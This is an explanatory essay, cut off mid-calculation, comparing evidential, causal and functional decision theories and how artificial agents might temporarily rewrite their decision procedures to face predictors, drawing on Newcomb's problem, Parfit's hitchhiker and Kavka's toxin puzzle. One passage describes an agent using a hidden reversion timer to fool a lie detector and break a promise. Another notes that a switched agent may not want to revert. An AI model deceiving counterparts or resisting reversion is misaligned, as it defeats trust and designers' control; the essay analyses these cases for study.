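# Precommitment and Temporary Changes of Decision Theory in Artificial Agents

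## The decision theories, precommitment, and what a temporary switch involves

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its available actions, given its beliefs and aims. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. A particular rule for choosing is also called a decision theory, and philosophers have proposed several. These rules almost always recommend the same action in everyday life, but they can recommend different actions when the agent faces a predictor, meaning someone who forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast.

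MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) that AI systems, unlike humans, may quite often meet exact copies of themselves or oracles that foresee what they will do. This is because other agents can copy or inspect their source code or their weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). A program that can edit itself can also follow one decision theory, change to another for a limited period, and then change back. Such a temporary switch may do the agent almost no harm or a great deal, depending mostly on what the agent meets in the meantime and on who knows about the switch.

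### Expected utility and three readings of "if"

The rival rules all start from expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea with a student who forgets, when deciding whether to study for an exam, that studying changes his chance of passing. He argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pass has a utility of 100, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and studying raises the chance of a pass from 40% to 90%. Then the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, and that of not studying is 0.4 × 100 = 40.

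The calculation uses the probability that he passes *if* he studies, and the theories part ways over that "if".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes it as an ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks what it would expect on learning that it had performed the act, and chooses the act that would be the best news. Write A for the act, O for what the agent has observed and U for utility. An EDT agent picks the act *a* with the highest

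E[ U | A = *a*, O = *o* ]

Levinstein and Soares (2020) object in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that this formula counts every correlation between the act and the world, including those the act does nothing to produce.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. Its usual formula borrows the "do" notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To evaluate do(A = *a*), the agent takes a diagram of what causes what, sets the act to *a* by hand, cuts the links from whatever would normally have produced the act, and lets the change spread to the act's effects and nowhere else. A CDT agent picks the act with the highest

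E[ U | do(A = *a*), O = *o* ]

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the newest of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from the thought that a choice is the output of a procedure, and that the same procedure may run in several places at once, for instance in the agent's own head, in a copy of the agent and in a predictor's simulation. An FDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output in all of them. If F(*o*) stands for what the agent's procedure outputs when its observations are *o*, the agent picks the act with the highest

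E[ U | do(F(*o*) = *a*) ]

In the FDT formula, the observation is inside F, whereas in the other two formulas it comes after the bar, as something the agent takes for granted before it weighs its options. An FDT agent therefore considers what the world would be like if its procedure gave this answer to this observation, which can include worlds where it would never have made the observation. MacDermott and colleagues call this feature updatelessness and treat it as one of two differences between FDT and CDT. The other is that the dependence in FDT is logical rather than physical.

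To use FDT's formula, an agent needs to know what depends on the output of its procedure, and nobody has a general method for finding out. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. It does little harm in the standard puzzles, because whoever writes the puzzle stipulates who is simulating whom, but it could matter a lot for a real program facing a real opponent.

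All three formulas tell the student to study, giving 80 for studying and 40 for not studying, because studying goes with passing only by helping to cause it and nobody is running a simulation of him. More generally, Yudkowsky and Soares state that the theories agree whenever every correlation between the act and the rest of the world comes from the act's own effects. Their plainest example is a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill, in which CDT and FDT agents both take the $100. (An EDT agent normally does too, but its formula is undefined for an act it is certain it will not perform, which can produce odd results.) This agreement makes it possible to switch theories temporarily with little effect on behavior. A causal agent that spends an afternoon as a functional agent, and faces only choices like these, does exactly what it would have done anyway.

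### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the theories recommend different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose forecasts have been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. She has since left, and the agent may now take either the opaque box alone or both boxes.

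Agents who take one box find the million 99% of the time:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Agents who take both boxes always get the $1,000, and find the million only when the predictor has slipped:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent and an FDT agent both use these figures and take one box. The EDT agent does so because taking one box is evidence that the box is full. The FDT agent reasons that the predictor based its forecast on a model of the agent's decision procedure, so it cannot sensibly imagine that procedure answering "both" while the forecast stays at "one". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding the same pair of numbers.

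A CDT agent calculates the value of each option differently. Let *p* be its probability that the million is in the box. Its choice now cannot affect *p*, since the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Taking one box is therefore worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is. The student's argument had the same form (whichever way things stand, one option is better), but the causal theorist thinks it is sound here because the act has no influence on how things stand. The predictor can follow this reasoning too. She foresees that a CDT agent will take both boxes, and CDT agents average $11,000.

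With these payoffs, the trouble arises even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin flip. If she is right with probability *q* whichever way the agent chooses, taking one box does better on average when *q* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which happens once *q* passes 50.05%. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) make the same point about artificial agents in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, using the example of a system whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

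Causal theorists know that they leave with less money. They usually reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that no rule can be blamed for doing badly when someone pays people to break it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the problem is "fair" because the predictor's forecast depends only on which boxes the agent will take, not on the theory that leads it to take them. Neither camp has persuaded the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry also describes a middle position that bears more directly on temporary switches. A causal theorist can accept that anyone who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still maintain that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. Someone who believes that CDT is correct can therefore have good causal reasons to stop acting on it for a while.

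### One theory on some days, another on others

Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper by noting, roughly, that CDT earns more than EDT in some dilemmas and less in others. An agent that switched to the better theory for each dilemma could therefore, in principle, do better than one that always used the same theory.

EDT does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem, but CDT does better in a puzzle that Levinstein and Soares call XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is then a sure sign that the house has no termites. But paying has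 no effect on whether there are termites, and the predictor can collect $1,000 from such an agent whenever her house has none, just by writing to her. CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay.

A person who uses EDT for the boxes and CDT for the letter therefore averages $979,000 more on the first day than someone who always follows CDT. On the second day, she saves the $1,000 that someone who always follows EDT would have paid even though the house was sound. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against both theories and offer FDT as a single rule that handles both days.

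The alternating person, however, needs some way of telling which day it is, and a rule that sorted dilemmas reliably would already do most of what a third decision theory would do. She also needs the predictor to foresee the switch. If the predictor expects her to reason causally about the boxes, it will leave the opaque box empty, and an unexpected switch to EDT that morning will leave her with nothing, $1,000 less than if she had kept using CDT.

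### Precommitment and self-modification

A precommitment is a step taken now that settles what one will do later, even if one would then prefer otherwise. It is one way to make a future choice foreseeable. The traditional example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them and has his crew tie him to the mast. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Revisited*, treats the story as an exception to the ordinary assumption that more options are better than fewer. Most people would rather have more money and more jobs to choose from, but giving up options can make sense when having them is harmful.

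Often the damage comes from a change in preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how people discount future rewards so that they come to prefer a small reward to a larger, later one as the small one gets close. For example, someone who sincerely plans to save for retirement prefers, each time a contribution is due, to indulge herself once more first. She has a reason to bind herself in advance because her preferences will change.

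An agent facing a predictor can have reason to bind itself even if its preferences never change. In a puzzle due to the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers a lift into town in return for $1,000, payable from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares put the value of rescue at $1,000,000. Once in town, a CDT agent would see nothing to gain by paying, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it in the desert. The driver leaves an EDT agent there too. Neither agent's preferences would have changed between the desert and the town, but both would have gained from a promise they could not break.

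How much such a promise is worth depends on the case. MacDermott and colleagues calculate its value in a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in one box if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it there, would leave the $1,000 in the other. CDT and EDT agents would take both boxes, so they usually see an empty box and average about $11,000. If they could bind themselves beforehand to take one box whenever the million is there, they would average $990,010. The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the box is empty and they are free to take the $1,000. An agent in this position should be willing to pay up to about $979,000 to be bound, but it would have to buy the binding before the predictor makes her prediction. After that, a CDT agent sees no benefit in being bound and would pay nothing for it.

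*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) stresses that commitment usually requires a sacrifice, such as restricting one's options or staking one's livelihood, and that if it were easy there would be no problem to solve. It also argues that an FDT agent facing an accurate predictor gets the benefit of commitment without that sacrifice, because it already acts as it would have wished to commit itself to act. This argument holds only to the extent that the predictor can read the agent accurately. A driver who cannot tell an FDT agent from a liar has no reason to give it a lift, but a signed, enforceable contract would satisfy her even then.

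A program has a way of binding itself that Ulysses lacked. Self-modification, in this setting, means that an agent changes its own decision procedure, which one can also picture as building a successor and handing over control. Soares and Fallenstein give a small example. Someone is about to copy a CDT agent and have it play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy, a game in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If the agent changes nothing, both versions will defect and it will get 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate, it will get 2. So CDT itself favours dropping CDT, provided the agent acts before the copying. Afterwards each version regards the other's choice as a separate matter and sees no reason to change. (The procedure that a causal agent would install in itself if it were free to do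 so goes by the name of son-of-CDT.)

An ordinary precommitment fixes one act, whereas a change of decision procedure affects every choice the agent makes until it changes back, including choices it did not foresee. This breadth is useful when an agent cannot list in advance all the predictors it will meet, but it also creates much of the downside.

Changing an agent's decision theory is also different from changing its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that an agent able to rewrite itself will keep its goals under three conditions: it judges future scenarios by its present utility function, it can predict how a modification would affect its later behaviour, and the reward function does not itself favour the modification. An agent could meet all three and still have reason to replace its decision theory. The agent about to play its copy wants the same thing before and after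 it rewrites itself, and changes only how it chooses.

### The parts of a temporary switch

In a temporary switch, an agent starts with one decision theory, adopts another, and later returns to the first. The window is the period in which the agent uses the adopted theory to make choices, and the reversion is the return to the first theory.

A temporary switch can start in several ways. The agent may plan it, for example because it expects to face a predictor on Tuesday. It may have a standing rule to switch whenever it recognises a certain kind of opponent. Or someone else may impose the switch, such as a designer who retrains the agent or an adversary who tampers with it. An agent that plans a switch expects it to be beneficial by the standards of its original theory, but an imposed switch need not benefit the agent at all.

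How long a temporary switch lasts matters less than which events happen during it. In Newcomb's problem, the important events are the prediction and the choice. Suppose a causal agent adopts one-boxing before the prediction and reverts before the choice, hoping to collect both the million and the $1,000. If the predictor looks only at the rule the agent is following on the day of the prediction, she will fill the box and the agent will get $1,001,000. But if she forecasts the choice itself, she will foresee the reversion and leave the box empty, so the switch has to last until the agent has chosen.

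A temporary switch can end at a set time, after a particular event, or when another party or the agent itself decides to end it. The agent's own decision is the least dependable of these, because during the switch the agent judges whether to go back by the theory it has adopted, not the one it left. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that, so far as they know, an FDT agent facing fair problems never has reason to give up FDT. If they are right, a causal agent that adopts FDT for a day will see no point in returning when the day is over, so it would do well to set a timer beforehand or leave the decision to someone else. Ulysses left the decision to untie him to his crew. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the orders beforehand or the one now shouting to be untied. In Homer, Ulysses had told them what to expect and what to do. A program's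 designers would need to leave equally clear instructions about which version of the agent has the authority to end the switch.

Opponents may differ in how much of the switch they can observe. One may know only the agent's original code, another its current code, another the whole schedule including the date of reversion, and another only what the agent does. Each will predict different behavior from the same agent. An opponent who knows the schedule can also choose whether to make an offer during the switch or after the agent has reverted.

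### Four costs

A temporary switch can have four disadvantages for the agent. One is the effort of rewriting the decision procedure, checking that it works, and convincing other people that the change is real.

The agent may also lose payoffs during the window because the adopted theory chooses worse than the original would have. With exams and banknotes it loses nothing. An agent that adopts EDT for the boxes and is slow to change back loses the $1,000 it sends in response to the termite letter. The size of the loss depends on the standard used to measure it. Yudkowsky and Soares measure a theory by the utility its followers achieve on average, and by that measure taking one box gains $979,000. A causal theorist would say that the same agent loses $1,000, because the box is already full or empty when it chooses. Average results are more useful to someone deciding whether to build an agent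 that switches, since they are what the builder will receive, but a committed causal theorist will not accept that this settles what is rational.

Some effects of a temporary switch last after it ends. A contract the agent signed during the switch still binds it afterward. An opponent who saw the agent pay knows that it sometimes does, and may try again. Anyone who copied the agent's code during the switch can keep running the copy.

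The reversion may also fail, because the timer breaks, somebody interferes, or the agent no longer wants to go back. If *r* is the chance of this and *L* is the loss from being stuck with the adopted theory, the expected cost is *r* × *L*. The switch is worthwhile when its gain exceeds the sum of this and the other three costs. Suppose a causal agent stands to gain $979,000 by switching for Newcomb's problem, and the other costs are zero. A 1% chance of never changing back would outweigh the gain only if being stuck cost more than $97.9 million. That loss is implausibly large for an agent that makes only small purchases all its life, but it might be realistic for one that manages a large fund and whose opponents would have years to study the theory it was stuck with.

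## A robbery victim who makes himself irrational for a few minutes

Derek Parfit, who devised the puzzle of the traveller stranded in the desert, also described a man who protects himself from a robber by making himself irrational for a short time. Parfit calls this case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery" in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him telephoning the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to start shooting his children, one by one, if he has not done so in five minutes. Handing over the gold looks like a mistake, because the family could then give the police the make and number of the robber's car, and he may well kill them all to prevent it. Refusing looks no better, because the robber will probably shoot one child to show that he means it.

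The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it before the robber can stop him. Within seconds he is reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and that the robber should therefore kill them. When the robber tortures him, the man cries out that it is agony and asks him to carry on. Nothing the robber can do will now get the safe open, so he can only run. The robber also has less reason to kill the family before he goes, since a man in this state is unlikely to write down the number of the robber's car.

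The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which lists drugging one's brain among several ways to escape extortion, along with moving somewhere remote, having one's assets legally impounded and breaking the hand one signs cheques with. These belong together because Schelling thought of rationality as a collection of separate attributes, some as mundane as a working hearing aid or a reliable postal service. An extortioner needs his victim to hear the threat, understand it and be able to hand over the money, so a victim who loses any of these abilities may be safer. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals sometimes seem to cultivate a careless attitude to injury, which makes them harder to discipline and better at making threats.

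### What the drug has to do

Before the man drinks, the robber might well get the safe opened by shooting a child. Afterwards, shooting a child would achieve nothing and use up time the robber needs for his escape. But the change protects the family only if the robber sees it, the man cannot undo it, and it ends without his having to decide to end it.

The drug protects the man only if the robber notices that it has made him irrational. Otherwise the robber takes him for a stubborn father and shoots the first child to change his mind. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, returned to the case and suggested that the drug might produce a characteristic look in the eyes, or that the robber might be convinced only because he watches the man drink it. Pretending to be mad would be better, since the man would keep his wits, but Parfit supposes that this robber could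 tell the difference. The robber must also be calm enough to see that shooting is now pointless, because someone too drunk or angry to work this out might shoot anyway.

The man must also be unable to reverse the change while the robber is in the house. If he had an antidote in his pocket, the robber could force him to take it and then repeat the threat once he was sane. Schelling gives a commercial example of a commitment with this weakness. A buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. He can no longer gain by paying more, so a seller who knows about the bet has reason to accept $16,000. But she could instead offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and he might well take it, because he collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The robber has nobody he can pay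 to make the man sane again.

Finally, the drug wears off by itself, whatever the man thinks about it at the time. Parfit remarks that if the man had to choose one state of mind for the rest of his life, he would do better to stay sane and hand over the gold. The drug is worth taking only because it is temporary, but a man who has taken it is very bad at judging when to stop. If he had to take a second pill to recover, he might refuse it precisely because he wanted to be well.

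It would be just as bad if the drug wore off too soon. A robber who knew how long it lasted could wait it out if he had time. This robber doesn't, because the police are on their way, so the drug only has to last until he gives up or they arrive. If the victim hadn't called the police, the same dose might have achieved very little.

### What the episode costs

The drug is already in the house, so the switch takes almost no effort, and most of the harm comes from what the man does before the drug wears off. In the 1984 version he may harm himself or his children before the police arrive, though Parfit thinks this risk is small because the man has no gun. In the 2001 version he beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, so they are gone when he recovers. He also goes through the torture, and he probably cannot help the police find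 the car.

Taking the drug is worth the risk only if the robber is dangerous enough. Suppose the robber has a 40% chance of killing the family if the man stays sane and a 5% chance if he takes the drug. The drug then makes the family safer as long as it adds less than a 35% chance that the man kills them himself. A 1% chance that he never recovers would be a serious further risk, but most fathers would probably accept it. If the robber had only threatened to break a window, even a slight risk of hurting a child would be too much.

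### Rational to become irrational

Parfit used the case to defend what he calls the Self-interest Theory, on which it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. On this theory, the man should take the drug, even though much of what he does afterwards is irrational. Parfit argues that this is not a defect, though the theory seems to recommend acting against it, because the theory gives people the aim of having lives that go well, not the separate aim of being rational. This man's life goes better if he is irrational for a quarter of an hour. Taking the drug is therefore rational, burning the manuscripts is irrational, and Parfit calls the combination "rational irrationality". The man could not have avoided acting irrationally, because not taking the drug would also have been irrational.

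The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, holding that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. He was mainly concerned with promises and other assurances. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The farmer whose crops ripen first wants help, and would rather return it than harvest alone. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the help once he has had it. If he judges each act only by its effects from that moment on, then like the traveller in the desert, he cannot give a sincere assurance. His neighbour therefore stays at home, and both harvest alone.

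Gauthier concludes that the farmer is deliberating in the wrong way. He argues that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible. A farmer who deliberates in Gauthier's way can give a sincere assurance, get the help and then return it, and he is rational throughout. Gauthier also considers the proposal that the farmer should instead make himself irrational, by coming to believe falsely that he has good reason to help. He finds nothing inconsistent in this, but he sees no need for an account on which rational deliberation defeats its own purpose when another account avoids the problem.

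Gauthier's principle works well for the farmers but much less well for the man with the drug. Gauthier accepted that the man's drugged acts are rational, and pointed out that they help him by convincing the robber that threats are useless. Parfit replied with a version of the story in which the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts has no good effects at all. The principle still counts the burning as rational, because it results from a state that is good for the man to be in. It would count as rational even if he burned them *because* he believed that this was irrational. That is very hard to accept. The man needs to be in the drugged state, but he does not need to burn anything, and a good reason for being in the state is not a reason for everything he does in it.

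Parfit also argues that Gauthier's principle gives the wrong answer when a disposition is useful only for a time. On a desert island, a man makes himself ignore all threats so that his companion, who keeps threatening to set off a bomb, cannot enslave him. Then, in a momentary lapse, the companion threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once thought it would be rational to refuse even then. He later allowed people to abandon a disposition that had made their lives worse. But if ignoring threats had already saved the man's life, the disposition would still have done him more good than harm overall, so under the revised principle he should still refuse to hand over the coconut and die.

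Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is beneficial. This covers the robbery and the island, but it weakens his defence of promises. Someone who could break a promise in secret would do better to become selfish just long enough to break it.

### Sticking to a plan without a drug

The philosopher Edward McClennen gave a related account in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) of what people should do about a plan whose later steps they will not want to take. A "myopic" chooser adopts the plan and drops it when the unwelcome step arrives. A "sophisticated" chooser foresees this, and either settles for a plan that he will carry out or gives something up to bind himself in advance. A "resolute" chooser adopts the better plan and carries it out because he adopted it, even though he would choose differently if he were starting again. The resolute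 farmer returns the help without needing a contract.

In the robbery, a resolute man could also try to do without the drug, by deciding never to open the safe and keeping to this while the robber took aim. He would avoid going mad, but he could rely on his resolve for protection only if the robber could see it. A robber can see a man reeling about the room, but he cannot see a resolution in the same way, and he may test it by shooting a child.

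### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case in which the agent's state of mind is visible and drugs don't help. The case grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he considered a nation that is confident it can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, provided it really intends to do so. Gauthier thought that if forming this intention was rational, retaliating would also be rational if deterrence failed. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that forming the intention could be rational, but thought that retaliating would not be.

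*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) replaces the missiles with a vial of poison. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention at midnight. If she has it, the money is in her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink, and she is then free to change her mind.

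She would happily be ill for a day in return for $1 million. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She can see this tonight, so she expects not to drink, and the scanner finds no intention to drink. Kavka does not allow her to hire a hypnotist, make herself forget the relevant facts, or arrange a penalty for not drinking, such as a hitman who would kill her. He concludes that people cannot intend whatever they like, because their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

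On Parfit's view, it would be rational for the woman to hire the hypnotist and irrational for her to drink. But the contract rules out hypnotists, so she gets nothing. She does better on Gauthier's view. In *Assure and Threaten*, he holds that it is rational to honour an assurance if doing so leaves one better off than if one had never given it. By the same test, it is rational for her to carry out an intention to drink, because $1 million and a day's illness are better than neither. She can therefore intend to drink, and she does drink. A resolute chooser gets the same result by adopting the plan and carrying it out.

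The advantage remains even if the scanner makes mistakes. Wapner (2024) models the puzzle with an imperfect lie detector and estimates that current methods are roughly 70% to 80% accurate. Suppose that the accuracy is 75% and that the billionaire pays anyone whose statement passes. Someone who sincerely intends to drink then has a 75% chance of getting the money, compared with 25% for a liar, so sincerity is worth $500,000 on average, less the day of illness.

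These winnings do not show that drinking is rational. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's replies. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, objects that Gauthier has not ruled out rational irrationality, so the intention could be rational and the drinking irrational. Gauthier himself conceded something close to this. He said that if a demon rewarded people for holding false beliefs about rationality, it would be rational to hold them, but they would still be false. The billionaire seems similar to that demon, so Parfit seems to have the better account of which acts are rational. However, someone who accepts his account will miss out on the $1 million unless she can use a hypnotist and the contract allows it.

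If the contract did allow hypnosis, she could do better than Gauthier's drinker. The hypnotist would implant the intention before midnight and arrange for it to fade by noon, and she would keep the money without being ill. But she could not know at midnight that the intention would fade, because she would then expect not to drink. The robbery victim's plan works even if he and the robber both know that the drug will wear off within the hour, because the robber needs the safe open now.

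## A causal agent that rewrites itself before Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's predictor is harder to satisfy than the robber, because she responds to what the agent will do later, while the robber responds to his victim's current state. A causal agent can still get the million if it learns of the problem early enough, because CDT itself then gives it a reason to change how it decides.

### The same edit at seven and at nine

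Suppose the agent is a program that can edit its own code. It knows that the predictor will read the code at 8:00, immediately fill the opaque box or leave it empty, and ask the agent to choose at 10:00. At 7:00 the agent considers replacing its decision procedure with one that takes only the opaque box. The edit would change the code the predictor reads and therefore her forecast, which determines whether the box holds a million dollars. These effects are causal, so CDT counts them. The agent's expected payoff is $990,000 if it makes the edit and $11,000 if it does not.

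At 9:00 the same edit looks worthless, because the box is already full or empty and taking only that box would give up the $1,000 for no gain. A causal agent that first learns of the problem at 9:00 therefore doesn't edit its code, and it takes both boxes at 10:00.

A causal agent would not edit itself at nine, after the predictor has made its forecast at eight, because it holds that forecast fixed when it compares editing with not editing. Agents who do make such edits leave with $990,000 on average, because a good predictor foresees the edit and fills the box.

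The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes on his blog that anyone who can commit before the prediction to taking one box should do so, and that this is uncontroversial. He means a strong form of commitment, in which the agent turns its later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything.

The causal agent wants a binding only if the binding would help cause a good outcome, not merely accompany one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives nearly all of them cancer. A CDT agent would turn down an offer to bind it never to smoke, even if the binding took effect before any cancer had spread, because the binding would do nothing about the lesion. But it would eagerly accept an offer to be bound, before the prediction, to take one box.

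The edit can affect the predictor's forecast only if she copies the agent's code after the edit is made. If she makes her forecast at 8:00 from a copy taken at 6:00, an edit at 7:00 is too late. The agent may not know which copy she has. The edit gains $979,000 on average if her copy includes it and loses $1,000 if her copy is older, so it is worth making if the chance that her copy includes it is above about 0.1%. Delay can therefore be expensive. If the agent knows only that she will read its code between 7:00 and 9:00, with every moment equally likely, each minute of delay during that period costs about $8,000 on average.

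### When the agent can change back

A timer in the new code could restore CDT at 9:00, in time for the agent to take the $1,000 as well. But a predictor who reads the code at 8:00 will find the timer and leave the opaque box empty.

| The agent's plan | Forecast at 8:00 | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Follow CDT all day | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Switch at 7:00, return to CDT at 9:00, choose at 10:00 | Both boxes | $11,000 |
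| Switch at 7:00, choose at 10:00, return to CDT at 11:00 | One box | $990,000 |
| Switch at 9:00 without the predictor foreseeing it, choose at 10:00 | Both boxes | $10,000 |

The adopted procedure has to stay in place from the moment the predictor collects her information until the agent has taken its box. Keeping it longer gains nothing here, and the agent would then also use it for unrelated choices that CDT might have handled better.

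A timer set for 11:00 would be safe only if the predictor kept to the schedule. If she planned to keep the agent waiting until noon, she would know that the timer would go off first, so she would leave the box empty. It is safer to restore the old code once the agent has taken a box, whenever that happens.

The agent must also give up its own power to end the window early, for much the same reason that the robbery victim had to be without an antidote. Suppose it leaves a causal supervisor running, with permission to restore the old code whenever this looks profitable. Once the predictor has decided whether to fill the box, the supervisor will calculate that restoring CDT is worth another $1,000, and do it. The predictor can read the supervisor's code too, so she will have left the box empty.

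### The hitchhiker's schedule

A causal agent in Parfit's hitchhiker is in a similar position, but it needs no advance notice. The driver stops, asks whether the agent will pay, and judges whether its answer is honest. An agent that can rewrite itself quickly enough could do so after the car stops and before it replies. If the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy, an agent that will pay loses $10,990 on average, including the rare cases when she wrongly leaves it behind, compared with $990,000 for an agent that will not pay.

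The temporary change of decision theory must last until the agent has been to the cash machine. If the agent set its timer to restore CDT at the city limits, it would be no more able to make a sincere promise than before the change.

The agent has to choose its temporary decision theory more carefully in the hitchhiker case than in Newcomb's problem. An agent facing an opaque box doesn't know whether the million is there, so it could adopt EDT for the morning and take one box because doing so would be evidence that the million is there. The hitchhiker in town already knows that it is safe, so an EDT agent would see paying only as a loss and refuse. The agent needs to adopt a procedure that pays even when it knows it has already been rescued.

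A hidden timer could also fool this driver, though it would not fool someone who read the code. A lie detector measures what the agent believes it will do. If a friend had put a timer in the program without telling the agent, the agent would promise sincerely, get its lift, switch to causal decision theory at the city limits and keep the money. This is the hypnotist's trick from the toxin puzzle, and it works only if the agent doesn't know it will switch. An agent that can inspect its own code might find it hard to stay unaware of the timer.

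### What a causal agent would install

A rule to take one box is enough for an agent that will face one predictor once. An agent that expects to meet many different predictors would want a more general successor, called son-of-CDT.

In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, Yudkowsky suggests that an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) that rewrites itself at seven in the morning would adopt "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am". LDT (logical decision theory) is the family that includes FDT. If a predictor learned about the agent after seven, her forecast is an effect of the rewrite, so the rewritten agent treats the forecast as depending on its own decision procedure's output and takes one box. If everything she knows about the agent dates from before seven, it treats the forecast as settled and takes both boxes.

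The time of the rewrite therefore continues to affect the new agent's choices. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes it as a moment of "magical significance" to that agent. If a predictor examined the original causal agent and inferred from it what the successor would be like, the successor takes both boxes. Any agents the successor builds inherit the same cutoff, so one built at noon would still base its choice on whether the predictor's information came from before or after seven.

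The causal agent has a motive to write such an exception, even though a plain LDT agent would do well against predictors no matter when they made their predictions. Suppose a predictor filled a box or left it empty at 6:00, and the agent will open it at 10:00. At 7:00 the causal agent can foresee that a plain LDT successor would leave $1,000 behind. It believes that nothing it installs now can affect the contents of the box, so it writes the exception to gain the $1,000. If the predictor foresaw this at 6:00, the box is empty. The exception makes little difference when so little is at stake, but a blackmailer with an old copy of the code could exploit the exception to take much more.

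A more general objection is that a causal agent would install whatever procedure its environment rewards, which need not resemble LDT. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that picks whichever option comes first alphabetically. The rule is terrible, but a predictor could pay a million dollars to everyone who follows it. A causal agent that expected to meet this predictor would install the rule, and would be right to do so by its own standards.

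The objection is sound. Yudkowsky's formula can hold only for an agent that expects fair problems, in which others respond to what it does and not to the procedure behind it. But the freedom to use a different procedure is useful for a temporary switch. An agent that will face one predictor on Tuesday does not need the best procedure for every possible opponent. A one-line rule may serve it better than LDT, because the rule is easier to write and easier for the predictor to check.

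A causal agent has reason to rewrite itself only if the predictor can tell that it has changed. If she can work out what a causal agent and a logical agent would each do with the boxes, but not which of them this agent will be, her forecast will be the same whether or not the agent rewrites itself. The rewrite then has no effect on what is in the box.

### Acting as if one had committed oneself

An FDT agent does not need to prepare at seven. If it first hears of the problem at nine, it still takes one box at ten, and a predictor who read its code at eight will have expected that. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it would be rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had.

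Noah Topper calls this "costless commitment" in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* and compares it with reputation. In a repeated game, a player may cooperate now so that others will trust him later. When an opponent can partly see how the agent decides, planning to defect can lose it some trust in the present round, before the agent acts.

Topper's version of the hitchhiker has a driver who detects lies with only 70% accuracy. An agent that refuses to pay still gets a free ride 30% of the time, and loses $700,000 on average. An agent that pays gets the ride 70% of the time, and its average loss is

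0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $300,700

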